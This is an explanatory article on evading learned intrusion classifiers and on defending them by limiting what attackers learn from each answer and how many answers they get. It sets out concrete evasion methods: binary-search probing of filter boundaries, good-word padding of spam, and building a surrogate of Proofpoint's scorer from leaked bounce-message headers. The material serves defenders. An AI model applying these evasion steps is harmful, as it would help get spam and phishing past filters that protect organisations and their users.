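# Mutated and zero-day attacks on learned intrusion classifiers, and defence by limiting what attackers can learn

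## Mutated attacks, new attacks and what a classifier's answers give away

A learned intrusion classifier is a program that labels an email, file, web request or network connection as malicious or benign, using patterns learned from past examples. Spam filters, antivirus products, web application firewalls and network monitors often contain one, usually alongside hand-written rules. To train it, engineers collect many inputs already known to be malicious or benign, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known labels as often as possible. The trained model then labels inputs that no person has examined.

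Attackers look for malicious inputs that the classifier labels benign. Security researchers call this evasion and distinguish it from attacks that corrupt the training examples. Much of evasion is trial and error, in which the attacker changes an input, sends it and sees whether it gets through. An input sent mainly to see how the classifier responds is a probe, or query. Each response helps the attacker a little, so besides building a better classifier, the defender can reveal less in each response or allow fewer responses. Simple arithmetic determines how much this helps the defender and how much it burdens the honest users who send nearly all of the traffic.

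### From a score to a decision

A classifier first turns the input into numbers called features. For an email, these might include how often certain words occur, how many links it contains and how old the sender's domain is. The model combines the features into one score, for instance between 0 (surely benign) and 1 (surely malicious). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. A deep neural network runs the features through many layers of similar sums. A threshold then converts the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.80, an email that scores 0.86 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.78 reaches the inbox.

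Suppose a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.86 and blocks it. The email's payload, the part that carries the attack, is a link to a fraudulent shop. The spammer keeps the link and adds a paragraph of ordinary office chatter, which lowers the score to 0.83, but the email is still blocked. A second paragraph lowers the score to 0.79, and the email gets through. If the filter returns its score each time (a score answer), the spammer can see after the first edit that office chatter works. If the filter returns only whether it blocked the email (a label-only answer), the first edit appears to have failed, and the spammer may give up on office chatter when one more paragraph would have worked.

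Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

### Mutated inputs and zero-day inputs

In May 2018 Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, published *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of how attackers get past classifiers. It sorts the inputs that cause trouble into two kinds. A mutated input is a known attack that someone has altered so that a particular classifier misses it. A zero-day input carries a kind of payload that the classifier has never seen.

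Bursztein's example of mutation comes from Gmail. A spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer therefore put an invisible part first and filled it with the names of reputable domains. The filter read these names but the recipient never saw them, and the advertisement did not change. This was a variation on an old method, in which spammers added innocent words to emails to lower their spam scores. Bursztein also described sellers who helped attackers evade detection. Some tested a customer's file against many antivirus products, and others disguised malicious documents and offered a warranty that nothing would detect them.

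In software security, "zero-day" usually refers to a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Here it means an attack that the classifier has not learned to recognise, which may involve no software flaw at all. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, large numbers of people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, using free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Google had not foreseen this, but caught it through anomaly detection, which flags activity that differs from a learned picture of normal use. A machine that starts mining uses its resources differently from ordinary customers' machines. Bursztein thought that new attacks tend to appear when a product launches or when some kind of abuse suddenly becomes profitable, and advised companies to rehearse an incident plan that includes a way to delay or halt processing while engineers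 repair the classifier.

Mutated and zero-day attacks call for different defences. Mutation depends on feedback from the classifier, so a defender can hope to hinder it by limiting that feedback. Hiding scores would not stop a zero-day input that works on the first attempt, because the attacker needs no feedback. Anomaly detection is better suited to new attacks that look strange than to mutated ones, which attackers often try to make look ordinary. *Input threats*, current guidance from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security advice, says anomaly detection is often ineffective against evasion because the attacker designs the input to resemble normal ones. The boundary between the two kinds of attack is loose in practice, since a variant can differ so much from the original attack that the training examples no longer help.

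Bursztein proposed three defences against mutated inputs. The first is to limit information leakage, which is anything an attacker can learn about the classifier from the defender's answers, error messages, alerts or timing. A service should give as little feedback as possible, delay it as long as it can, and avoid detailed error codes and confidence values. The second is to limit probing by capping how many inputs one account or internet address may submit. The third is to combine different types of detectors, so that a payload has to get past all of them at once. In 2018, Gmail combined a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some techniques that Bursztein did not disclose.

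Combining detectors helps less when an attacker can test against the combined system. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks evade both. But an attacker who can test variants will select the ones that both detectors miss, so the 1% figure no longer holds. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If either detector alone can block an input, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of benign traffic, together they can wrongly flag nearly 0.2%. This increase matters more than it seems to because the base rate of attacks is low.

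### How much one answer tells

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies were equally likely. If a classifier can return k different answers, a single answer carries at most log2(k) bits. A blocked-or-allowed answer carries at most 1 bit, and an alert with four severity levels carries at most 2. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits.

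The maximum applies only when all the answers are equally likely. For a two-way answer in which "blocked" comes up with probability p, the average information is

H = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p).

With p at 99.9% this comes to about 0.011 bits. The attacker already knew the reply would almost certainly be "blocked", so they learn very little from it. Nearly ninety such answers would add up to one bit.

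What do these fractions mean for the number of probes? Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a lower limit. In general terms, the number of queries an attacker needs grows as log(1/ε)/I, where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept and I is the information in each answer. Halving the leak doubles the work. One version of their limit covers an attacker who has to pick the right one out of K equally likely possibilities:

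N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log2(K) − 1) / I.

For a million possibilities and a 1% chance of error, the numerator is about 18.7 bits. An attacker who receives 6.7 bits per answer needs at least 3 probes. The minimum rises to 19 at 1 bit per answer and to more than 1,600 at 0.011 bits. In experiments on seven language models, Kaneko and Baldwin found that the number of queries fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the leak when the attacker used each answer to choose the next query. This relationship did not hold for attackers who worked through a fixed list, because they ignored the answers.

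These are only lower bounds, and a defender should not treat them as guarantees, because the attacker chooses the probes. A classifier may block 99.9% of ordinary malicious traffic, but an attacker who has found one email that passes and one that fails can try emails in between, where either answer is about equally likely. Each label then gives the attacker close to one bit of information. Seven such answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, more than a two-digit score can express, so by this estimate hiding the score makes the attack perhaps seven times as long. OWASP's guidance acknowledges that attackers can estimate a hidden confidence value by sending small variations and seeing when the output changes.

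To evade a classifier, an attacker needs only one input that works, not a map of the classifier. If one variant in 200 gets through, blind guessing finds one after 200 tries on average, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. When only one answer in a thousand is "allowed", the average answer tells the attacker almost nothing, but an "allowed" answer carries about 10 bits and identifies an input that gets through.

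How much an attacker has to learn also depends on the model. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks (2020)* uses the number of queries an attacker can make to describe a scale from no knowledge of a classifier to full knowledge. With unlimited queries, an attacker can learn the classifying function exactly. The paper gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed, based on the entropy of the decision boundary, which is roughly how uncertain an outsider is about where the trained model separates the classes. Some learning algorithms leave more of this uncertainty than others, which would make their models harder to probe even when they are no more accurate.

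### How fast the answers come

The other quantity a defender controls is the number of answers per day. Let an attack need N probes, and let a rate limit allow r probes a day from each account. An attacker with m accounts finishes in

T = N / (m · r) days.

At a limit of 100 probes a day per account, an attacker who needs 10,000 probes takes 100 days with one account. By then, the defender may have retrained the classifier or noticed the account. With 100 accounts under the same limit, the attacker needs only one day.

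Underground forums sell accounts and internet addresses in bulk, and Bursztein named the widespread use of rate limits as a major reason. The addresses often belong to computers that criminals have compromised. A rate limit therefore makes an attack more expensive rather than impossible. To finish within T days an attacker needs N/(r·T) accounts, and the defence is worth whatever those accounts cost. OWASP recommends making accounts expensive to obtain, with identity checks, multifactor authentication or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). It also suggests a cap on total use across all accounts, which the attacker cannot get round by buying more. However, a flood of probes can use up the total cap and shut out everybody else.

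OWASP puts N, the number of queries an evasion attack needs, at thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and about a tenth of that for one who knows everything. In its example, an attack of 10,000 interactions at one a minute takes about 167 hours, or a week. Attacks that make small local changes to an image can succeed after tens of queries, so a limit of 100 a day would not delay them by even one day. N falls to zero when the attacker prepares everything on a surrogate model, a private copy or imitation of the defender's classifier, and sends only the finished attack.

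The effects of limiting leakage and limiting probing multiply. An attacker gathers at most m · r · I bits a day, so cutting both the information per answer and the number of answers to a tenth cuts that maximum to a hundredth. Delaying answers slows any attack in which each round depends on the previous answer, and extra accounts cannot undo this. If the defender holds back every answer for a day, such an attack with 50 rounds takes 50 days. Some defenders also hold back the unknown input itself, or store past inputs and check them for signs of probing (stateful detection).

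Some defenders cannot limit how many inputs their classifier checks for each user. OWASP lists security monitors that must analyse all traffic among the exceptions to its advice on rate limits. A network monitor can hardly stop inspecting a customer's connections after the first hundred. To enforce a limit, it would have to refuse further connections, and most of the people it turned away would be legitimate users.

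### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with 99% detection and a 1% false positive rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 20 of which are attacks. The classifier catches 19.8 of the 20 on average, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,980 legitimate requests, so roughly one alarm in 500 is real. For true and false alarms to be equal in number, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.002%.

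The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The paper opens with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

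For computers, Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen machines that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, make 20 intrusive records in a million. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(intrusion | alarm) = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f),

where b is the base rate (here 0.00002), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two alarms in three are genuine. If detection drops to 70%, the figure is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, even perfect detection leaves only about 2% of alarms genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would bother to look. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, set the limit on what an intrusion detector can do.

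The result depends on attacks being rare. If half of a million emails were spam, the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would yield 495,000 correct flags and 5,000 wrong ones, so the filter would be usable. Axelsson also assumed the base rate, and called for someone to measure the real one.

Yang, Chen and colleagues came close to doing so in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They obtained 115 million network alerts, covering April 2018 to July 2022, from the security operations centre (the team that watches for and investigates attacks) of a supercomputing institute in Illinois. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. These came from only a handful of events, because one break-in can set off many alerts. In November 2021, one compromised database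 server produced about 1,100.

The remaining 99.99% were not all errors, however. At least 27% of the alerts concerned real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps on purpose. In interviews for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, practitioners also attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. Analysts still have to check these alerts, but the distinction matters a good deal when training classifiers, because a model cannot learn from network traffic alone that the outdated program is there on purpose.

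Yang and colleagues' numbers come from one unusually open research network, and a rule engine produced the alerts, so they measure the load on people better than the error rate of any learned classifier. Reducing that load by flagging less also carries a risk, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were already undetectable from the network alerts.

Recent surveys agree that teams cannot keep up with their alerts, but they differ so widely on how many arrive that their averages are a poor guide to any particular team's load. A 2026 survey of 649 practitioners, paid for by the security vendor Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, put the average at 4,330 a day, of which organisations investigate 37%. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), another vendor's survey, gives a median of about 100 and a mean near 1,000, so a few very large organisations raise the mean to about ten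 times the median. The figures also differ partly because people count different things. At the centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), filtering reduced thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds, and more than half of the alerts its researchers examined had no precedent that could help an analyst.

The staffing arithmetic is more robust. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper from a security training institute, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts full time. Newer technology has not ended complaints about false positives. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named them as a main challenge in detection, up from 64% a year earlier.

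### Choosing where to put the threshold

If the score is a true probability p that the input is malicious, the best threshold depends on the harm F of blocking a benign input and the harm M of letting an attack through. Blocking does less expected harm whenever p exceeds F/(F + M). This threshold is 0.90 if a wrongful block is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. Raw scores are seldom true probabilities, because training data usually contains a far larger share of attacks than live traffic does, so a raw score of 0.90 can greatly overstate the danger.

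Two Google products from 2018 sit at opposite ends. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, explained that Gmail's users hate to lose an important email but will put up with deleting the occasional piece of spam. Google therefore tuned the filter to put only 0.05% of good emails in the spam folder, and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox. Account recovery, in which somebody who has lost a password tries to prove ownership, calls for the reverse. Letting a hacker take over the account is far worse than turning away the rightful owner, so the classifier has to refuse when in doubt. (Bursztein's post calls the hacker's success a "false positive", since there the classifier's positive answer is that the person is genuine. In the terms used for intrusion classifiers it is a missed attack.)

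The further a defender moves the threshold to reduce one kind of error, the faster the other kind grows. Bursztein illustrated this with invented numbers in which cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting the first to 0.1% might raise the second to 2%. At Axelsson's base rate, such a rise in false positives would make the classifier unusable, so a defender facing new mutated inputs cannot simply lower the threshold until the classifier catches them.

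Companies also change their settings slowly, to avoid blocking programs they need. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes Microsoft's advice for the blocking policies in its endpoint security product, which monitors individual computers. An organisation should first run each policy in audit mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. It should then monitor false positives for 30 days and add exceptions for the programs the business depends on before switching on blocking. This process takes at least 30 days, while the attacker with 100 accounts needed one day for 10,000 probes.

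For the errors that remain, Bursztein recommended human review of doubtful cases, a way to appeal, and an explanation of why the system blocked something. Gmail put a red banner above each spam email to explain in simple terms why it was dangerous. This helps honest users. It is also in tension with the advice, published a month later, to keep feedback minimal, because a spammer can open a Gmail account too, send it a test email and read the banner.

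## Spam filters: how few answers an attacker needs, and the scores Proofpoint exposed

Spammers rarely know how a filter works, but they can send messages to an account it protects and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out what spammers can achieve with these blocked-or-allowed answers. They assumed an attacker who knows which features the filter uses but not how much each one counts, and who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely.

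The allowed message may be an ordinary letter that sells nothing, so the spammer wants a better one. Let b be the message with the best sales pitch, described by its features b₁, b₂ and so on. The cost of sending some other message x is its weighted distance from b:

cost(x) = c₁ · |x₁ − b₁| + c₂ · |x₂ − b₂| + … + cₙ · |xₙ − bₙ|,

where each c measures how much a one-unit change in that feature hurts the pitch. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The spammer's problem is to find the cheapest message that the filter allows, or one that costs at most k times as much, without needing an absurd number of probes.

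Some filters make this impossible. If a filter allows exactly two messages and blocks everything else, a spammer who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying a number of messages that doubles with every added feature. Nobody could use such a filter for email, though. Many of the spam filters in use in 2005 were linear, which made them far easier to work out.

### Halving the gap

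A linear filter blocks a message when the weighted sum of its features exceeds the threshold. To find the weights, the attacker turns a blocked message into an allowed one, one feature at a time. When the filter's decision changes, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then varies that feature alone to find the boundary.

Suppose the filter blocks a spam email that contains no office chatter but allows the same email with 1,024 words of it. The attacker can find the minimum number of words needed by halving the remaining range with each probe. The first probe has 512 words. If the filter blocks it, the minimum is higher, and the next probe has 768. If the minimum is 700, the probes run 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698, 699, and the tenth answer identifies it. Ten answers are always enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, whereas trying every length in turn could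 take a thousand probes. A range of about a million steps would take 20.

The attacker can then use the boundary to measure the other features. With 640 words of chatter, the email is 60 words short of getting through. The attacker adds lines quoted from an old business letter to this version, and finds how many it needs by again halving the range. If 12 lines are enough and 11 are not, one quoted line counts about as much as five words of chatter. The same procedure gives the relative weight of every other feature.

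The attacker then divides each feature's weight by the harm that changing it does to the pitch. Because contributions to the score add up, the least harmful plan is to change only the feature with the highest ratio. If a quoted line hurts the pitch twice as much as a word of chatter but changes the score five times as much, 140 quoted lines have the same effect on the score as 700 words of chatter and do less than half the harm. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters with adjustable features this method comes as close to the optimum as the attacker likes, and that the number of probes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

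If the filter returned scores, the attacker could skip the halving and send just one extra probe per feature, because the change in the score is the feature's weight. In the toy example, hiding the score makes the spammer send about ten probes instead of one. Counting the bits in each answer gives a similarly modest factor.

### Words that are either present or absent

The filters that Lowd and Meek tested recorded only whether a word occurred, so the attacker had no amounts to halve, which makes the filter much harder to learn. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

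The spammer doesn't need this knowledge. The attack starts from the allowed message, which differs from the ideal spam in many words. It undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. It also tries replacing two changes with a single new one. When neither step works any longer, the message contains at most twice as many changes as the best possible one, provided that all changes are equally undesirable to the spammer. If a message with fewer than half as many changes also got through, at least one of its changes would have to do more to get the message past the filter than some two of the current changes combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

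To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. A naive Bayes filter weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email. A maximum entropy (maxent) filter sets all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. The simulated attacker tried each attack 1,000 times.

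With a vocabulary of 23,000 dictionary words, the attack took a median of 261,000 probes and 23 changed words against naive Bayes, and 119,000 probes and 10 changed words against maxent. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 probes, while the number of changed words rose only to 34 and 12. More than half the messages were within 17% of the minimum number of changed words, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start because the attacker found no single word that changed the filter's answer (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maxent). A real spammer could start again from another pair of messages.

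Tens of thousands of probes is far more than the ten in the toy example. The number is higher partly because there are thousands of words to test, and partly because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to use few probes.

### Lists of good words

For a spammer sending millions of emails, a list of words that the filter strongly associates with legitimate email is more useful than one perfected message, because the same words work on many spams. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (also 2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam past the same kinds of filter.

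The first attempts added words to spam without any feedback from the filter. Random dictionary words backfired, probably because so many spammers had already padded their emails with them. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) accordingly reported that adding random or common words without feedback was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. However, a spammer can compare two public collections of text and choose words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. With the best choice of collection, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. Limits on answers or probes don't affect this attack, because the spammer never queries the filter.

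An attacker can shorten the list by probing the filter. The attacker first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good one. Starting with a blatant spam wouldn't work, because the filter would block it whichever word the attacker added. A slower version of the attack also ranks the good words by adding a good word and a spammy word together. If the message still gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one.

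| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Probes | Words needed, maxent | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The attacker gets most of the benefit from the early probes. Against maxent, the first 4,262 probes cut the list by 129 words, and the next 65,000 or so cut it by only 11 more. At 100 probes a day per account, the quicker attack on naive Bayes would take a month from one account and less than a day from 100. The slower one would take 20 months from one account and about six days from 100.

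Whether that is worth the effort depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. By this reasoning, a small company would seem safe unless it buys the same filter as thousands of other companies, in which case a spammer can spread the effort of probing over all of them.

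Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool, so a comparison on old spam alone would have favoured the more vulnerable filter. At the same false positive rate, maxent missed 31% less spam. It did so by giving a few features very large weights. Its most favourable feature alone moved a typical blocked spam 63% of the way to the score needed to reach the inbox, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training maxent to prefer smaller weights raised the number of words that the attacks needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

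If anything, the experiments favoured the defender. Both filters ran with a false positive rate of 10%, compared with Gmail's 2018 target of 0.05%, though some of the 10% reflected mistakes in the volunteers' labels. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the attacks became easier, because blocked spam needed a smaller change in score to fall below the higher threshold.

### Wrong answers on purpose, and retraining

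A filter could deliberately give some wrong answers to mislead an attacker. Lowd and Meek doubted this would help much, because the attacker can send more test messages and average out the errors. Suppose the filter reverses 10% of its answers at random. An attacker who sends each probe five times and goes by the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker has to send five times as many messages, but the filter also misplaces a tenth of honest users' email. Confining the errors to messages near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail would spare most users, but the inconsistent answers could show the attacker where that boundary is.

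Looking for lists of unrelated words does not help much either, since a spammer can find or write plausible paragraphs that contain them.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the spam was padded with up to 100 words from the quicker attack's lists, and 87% less when the words came from the slower attack's lists. Maxent blocked over 99% less under either attack. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, padded the spam among them in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam, padded or not, as the original filters had blocked before the attack.

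This preliminary experiment tested the retrained filter against words that the spammer had found by probing the old one. A spammer can probe the new filter too, so the outcome depends on whether defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The authors "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can. The defender also needs correctly labelled samples of the padded spam, which are hard to get if nobody reports the messages that got through.

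### How Proofpoint's scores reached outsiders

All of this assumes that the spammer has an account behind the filter. Anyone can open one with a free email service, but companies don't give accounts to outsiders. Proofpoint, a security vendor, sells a gateway called Email Protection that scans email before it reaches a company's mail server. In 2019, two researchers showed that outsiders could get scores from it, which are more useful to an attacker than blocked-or-allowed answers.

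The gateway wrote its spam scores into an email header, a line of technical information that most mail programs hide. The scores were meant for the customer, but a sender could get them without an account by writing to an address that did not exist. The gateway could scan the email, add the header and pass it on to the mail server behind it, which would find no such mailbox and return the email as a bounce message with the scores still attached.

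A company could easily overlook this because both systems were behaving normally. The gateway annotated email for its customer, and the mail server notified a sender of a failed delivery. An email that the gateway blocked would presumably not have bounced in this way. But scores also distinguish between allowed emails, which an allowed-or-blocked answer cannot do.

The researchers, Nick Landers and Will Pearce, worked at the security firm Silent Break Security. In *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the DerbyCon conference, they discussed how red teams (specialists whom organisations hire to attack them) could use machine learning. The code came out with the talk. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code as a tool that builds a "copy-cat model" from scored datasets taken from Proofpoint's system.

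MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The researchers sent many emails through the gateway and collected the scores from the headers. Each header held several scores, so they checked how these correlated and chose one named mlxlogscore, which correlated with the spam and phishing scores. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a neural network as a surrogate model to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.

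Scores make this much easier. If a filter only added up word weights, the attacker would get one equation from each scored email, in which the weights of its words sum to the score. Solving for a thousand unknown weights would take about a thousand suitably varied emails. From a blocked-or-allowed answer, the attacker learns only whether the sum is above or below the threshold, which is little help unless the sum is close to it. A score is useful for any email, so the researchers didn't need to find emails near the threshold first. Proofpoint's engine may have been more complicated than a sum, but a neural network can also learn more complicated relationships.

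Once the attackers had the surrogate model, they could search it for influential words without sending Proofpoint anything. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" improved the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it worse. They then used these findings to write malicious emails that the real system scored favourably. A limit on probes would have restricted only the earlier step of collecting scores.

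MITRE ATLAS gives no success rate for the attack and describes the number of emails only as "many". ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*, an index entry for the code repository, lists a total size of about 21 megabytes, but that includes both code and data and can't be converted into a count of emails. The case is good evidence that the method can work against a commercial product, but it can't be compared with Lowd and Meek's tables or used to estimate what share of spam would have reached an inbox.

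Two years later, Pearce was leading a team at Microsoft that attacks the company's own AI systems. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi (2021) generalised from this kind of work, saying that a bare label is useful to an attacker, a label with a score is more useful, and scores for several labels are the most useful. Their slides listed Proofpoint's headers among the places to look, and recommended building a copy of the target model "all the time".

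### Which parts of Proofpoint's reply answer the attack

MITRE also runs the CVE catalogue, which assigns numbers to publicly known security flaws. *CVE-2019-20634*, published on 30 March 2020, records the leak and gives it a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The rating covers only the small loss of confidentiality from exposing the scores, and leaves out any harm from emails that an attacker might later get past the filter.

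In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint gave the flaw the same severity and accepted that it affected all versions of Email Protection, but argued that the attack relied on assumptions that did not hold for most customers. Some of its arguments are much stronger than others.

Proofpoint's best reply concerns a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. An attacker who collects scores in bulk needs them all to come from the same model. If each recipient has a different model, scores from one address are a poor guide to another, and the engine presumably has no history to learn from for an address that does not exist. Proofpoint added that the "vast majority" of its customers used this engine alongside the older one, MLX, whose scores the researchers had copied. For those customers, a good MLX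 score alone would not get spam delivered. This answers the attack as the researchers carried it out, but how completely depends on how much the scoring differs between recipients, and Proofpoint published no measurements. It also does not help the minority of customers who ran only MLX.

Proofpoint also pointed out that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. These updates make the attack harder and its results shorter-lived, but they don't prevent it. An attacker would have to send about ten probes a second to complete even the quicker of the 2005 attacks between updates. But the results remain useful across updates as long as the good words stay good, and a word that is common in legitimate business email will probably keep a favourable weight until it appears in a lot of the spam used to train the filter. Retraining worked for Lowd and Meek because the new training data contained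 the padded messages. Five-minute updates would work the same way against a large campaign that Proofpoint noticed quickly, but a handful of carefully worded emails to one company would provide far less data for retraining.

Another argument was that mlxlogscore was an interim value, which the product did not use directly to block spam. This corrects accounts such as the one in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. AVID describes a system that labels an email as spam when its overall score is too low, which makes the copied score sound like the final verdict. Still, something later in the process presumably depends on the interim score, so words that improve it should usually improve the outcome too, only less reliably. The attacker can make up for that with a few more attempts.

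Finally, the company said that MLX detected only spam, and that other products, which the flaw did not affect, dealt with viruses and malware. An email that carried a malicious file past the spam engine would therefore still have had to get past a malware detector. The company's statement is less reassuring about fraudulent emails that contain only text, especially since the researchers chose mlxlogscore partly for its relationship with the phishing score.

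### Closing the leak, and what customers lose

Proofpoint recommended that customers switch on recipient verification, which makes the gateway check that an address exists before passing an email on. Emails to invented addresses then never reach the mail server behind the gateway, so the server sends no bounce messages containing the scores. The company described this as existing best practice, which suggests that the leak affected only customers who had not set up their systems as advised. The fix has very little downside. Rejecting unknown addresses does show a sender which addresses are real, but the bounce messages already did that.

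Recipient verification leaves the header on every delivered email, where an employee can still read it, as can an attacker who has taken over an employee's mailbox. The second measure, which Proofpoint listed as optional, was to stop adding the header altogether. An attacker with a mailbox can then see only which messages arrive, and on the 2005 figures would need a few thousand probes to find a useful list of words.

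Removing the header has drawbacks, though small ones by Proofpoint's account. The company said that the product worked just as well without it, and that customers mostly used it to see scoring results in other systems further along the email's path. But if a supplier's invoice lands in the spam folder, an administrator can no longer tell from the email itself how narrowly it missed the inbox, or whether an exception would be safe. Any downstream system that sorts email by score also stops working. Keeping the scores in a log that only administrators can read would help the administrator but would not fix the downstream systems.

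Coarser scores would be a compromise. MITRE ATLAS suggests obscuring numerical outputs, for example by reducing their precision, and recommends limiting queries. Using ten bands instead of 999 values would still let an administrator tell a near miss from blatant spam. But it would only cut the information in each score from about ten bits to 3.3, so an attacker might make up the difference by sending three times as many emails, which is little deterrent when misspelt addresses are free.

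*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes another approach, which keeps the model's answers exact but makes users solve a computational puzzle before they can read them. The puzzles are harder for accounts whose queries have revealed more about the model, so ordinary users would barely notice them, while somebody building a surrogate would need increasing amounts of computation. This suits a service that people query through accounts. It would not have helped Proofpoint, because the people who received its scores had no accounts and had not asked for the scores. An attacker who can spread queries over many accounts would also keep each puzzle easy.

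Proofpoint still relies on secrecy for part of its protection. In its June 2026 model card, a public description of its detection systems, Proofpoint (2026) declines to disclose how it trains its models, to protect its detection methods. The 2019 attack did not require that information, because Pearce and Landers chose their own type of model and fitted it to the scores. The card also describes two more relevant defences. Proofpoint uses several layers of detection, which also examine the reputation of senders and links, and a spammer cannot improve a sender's bad reputation by adding the word "asset" to a message. It also retrains its models using false alarms and missed attacks that analysts have confirmed.

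## Network payload detectors that kept part of their model secret

Some learned classifiers inspect packets, the small blocks of data that computers send over a network, on their way to a server. Normally only the defender's staff see the alerts, so an outsider who sends a suspicious packet gets no score and often no reply. Between 2004 and 2006, a group at Columbia University published two such detectors, PAYL and Anagram. Other researchers showed that they could get attacks past PAYL without any feedback from it, and the Columbia group responded by keeping part of Anagram's procedure secret.

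### PAYL and the frequency of bytes

*Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) introduced PAYL, short for payload anomaly detection. A packet's payload is its contents, whether harmful or not. PAYL needs no examples of attacks. It measures how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets, and flags packets whose frequencies look different. For example, web requests consist mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, whereas the machine code in many attacks contains many unprintable bytes.

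Normal contents depend on the service and on the size of the packet, since long packets more often carry pictures or programs. PAYL therefore keeps a separate profile for each port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for the web) and each packet length, and merges the profiles of neighbouring lengths if they are nearly the same. A profile holds the average frequency yᵢ of each byte value and its standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how much that frequency usually varies. If xᵢ is the frequency in a new packet, the packet's distance from the profile is

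d = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (σᵢ + α),

where the sum runs over all byte values. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a value never occurred in training.

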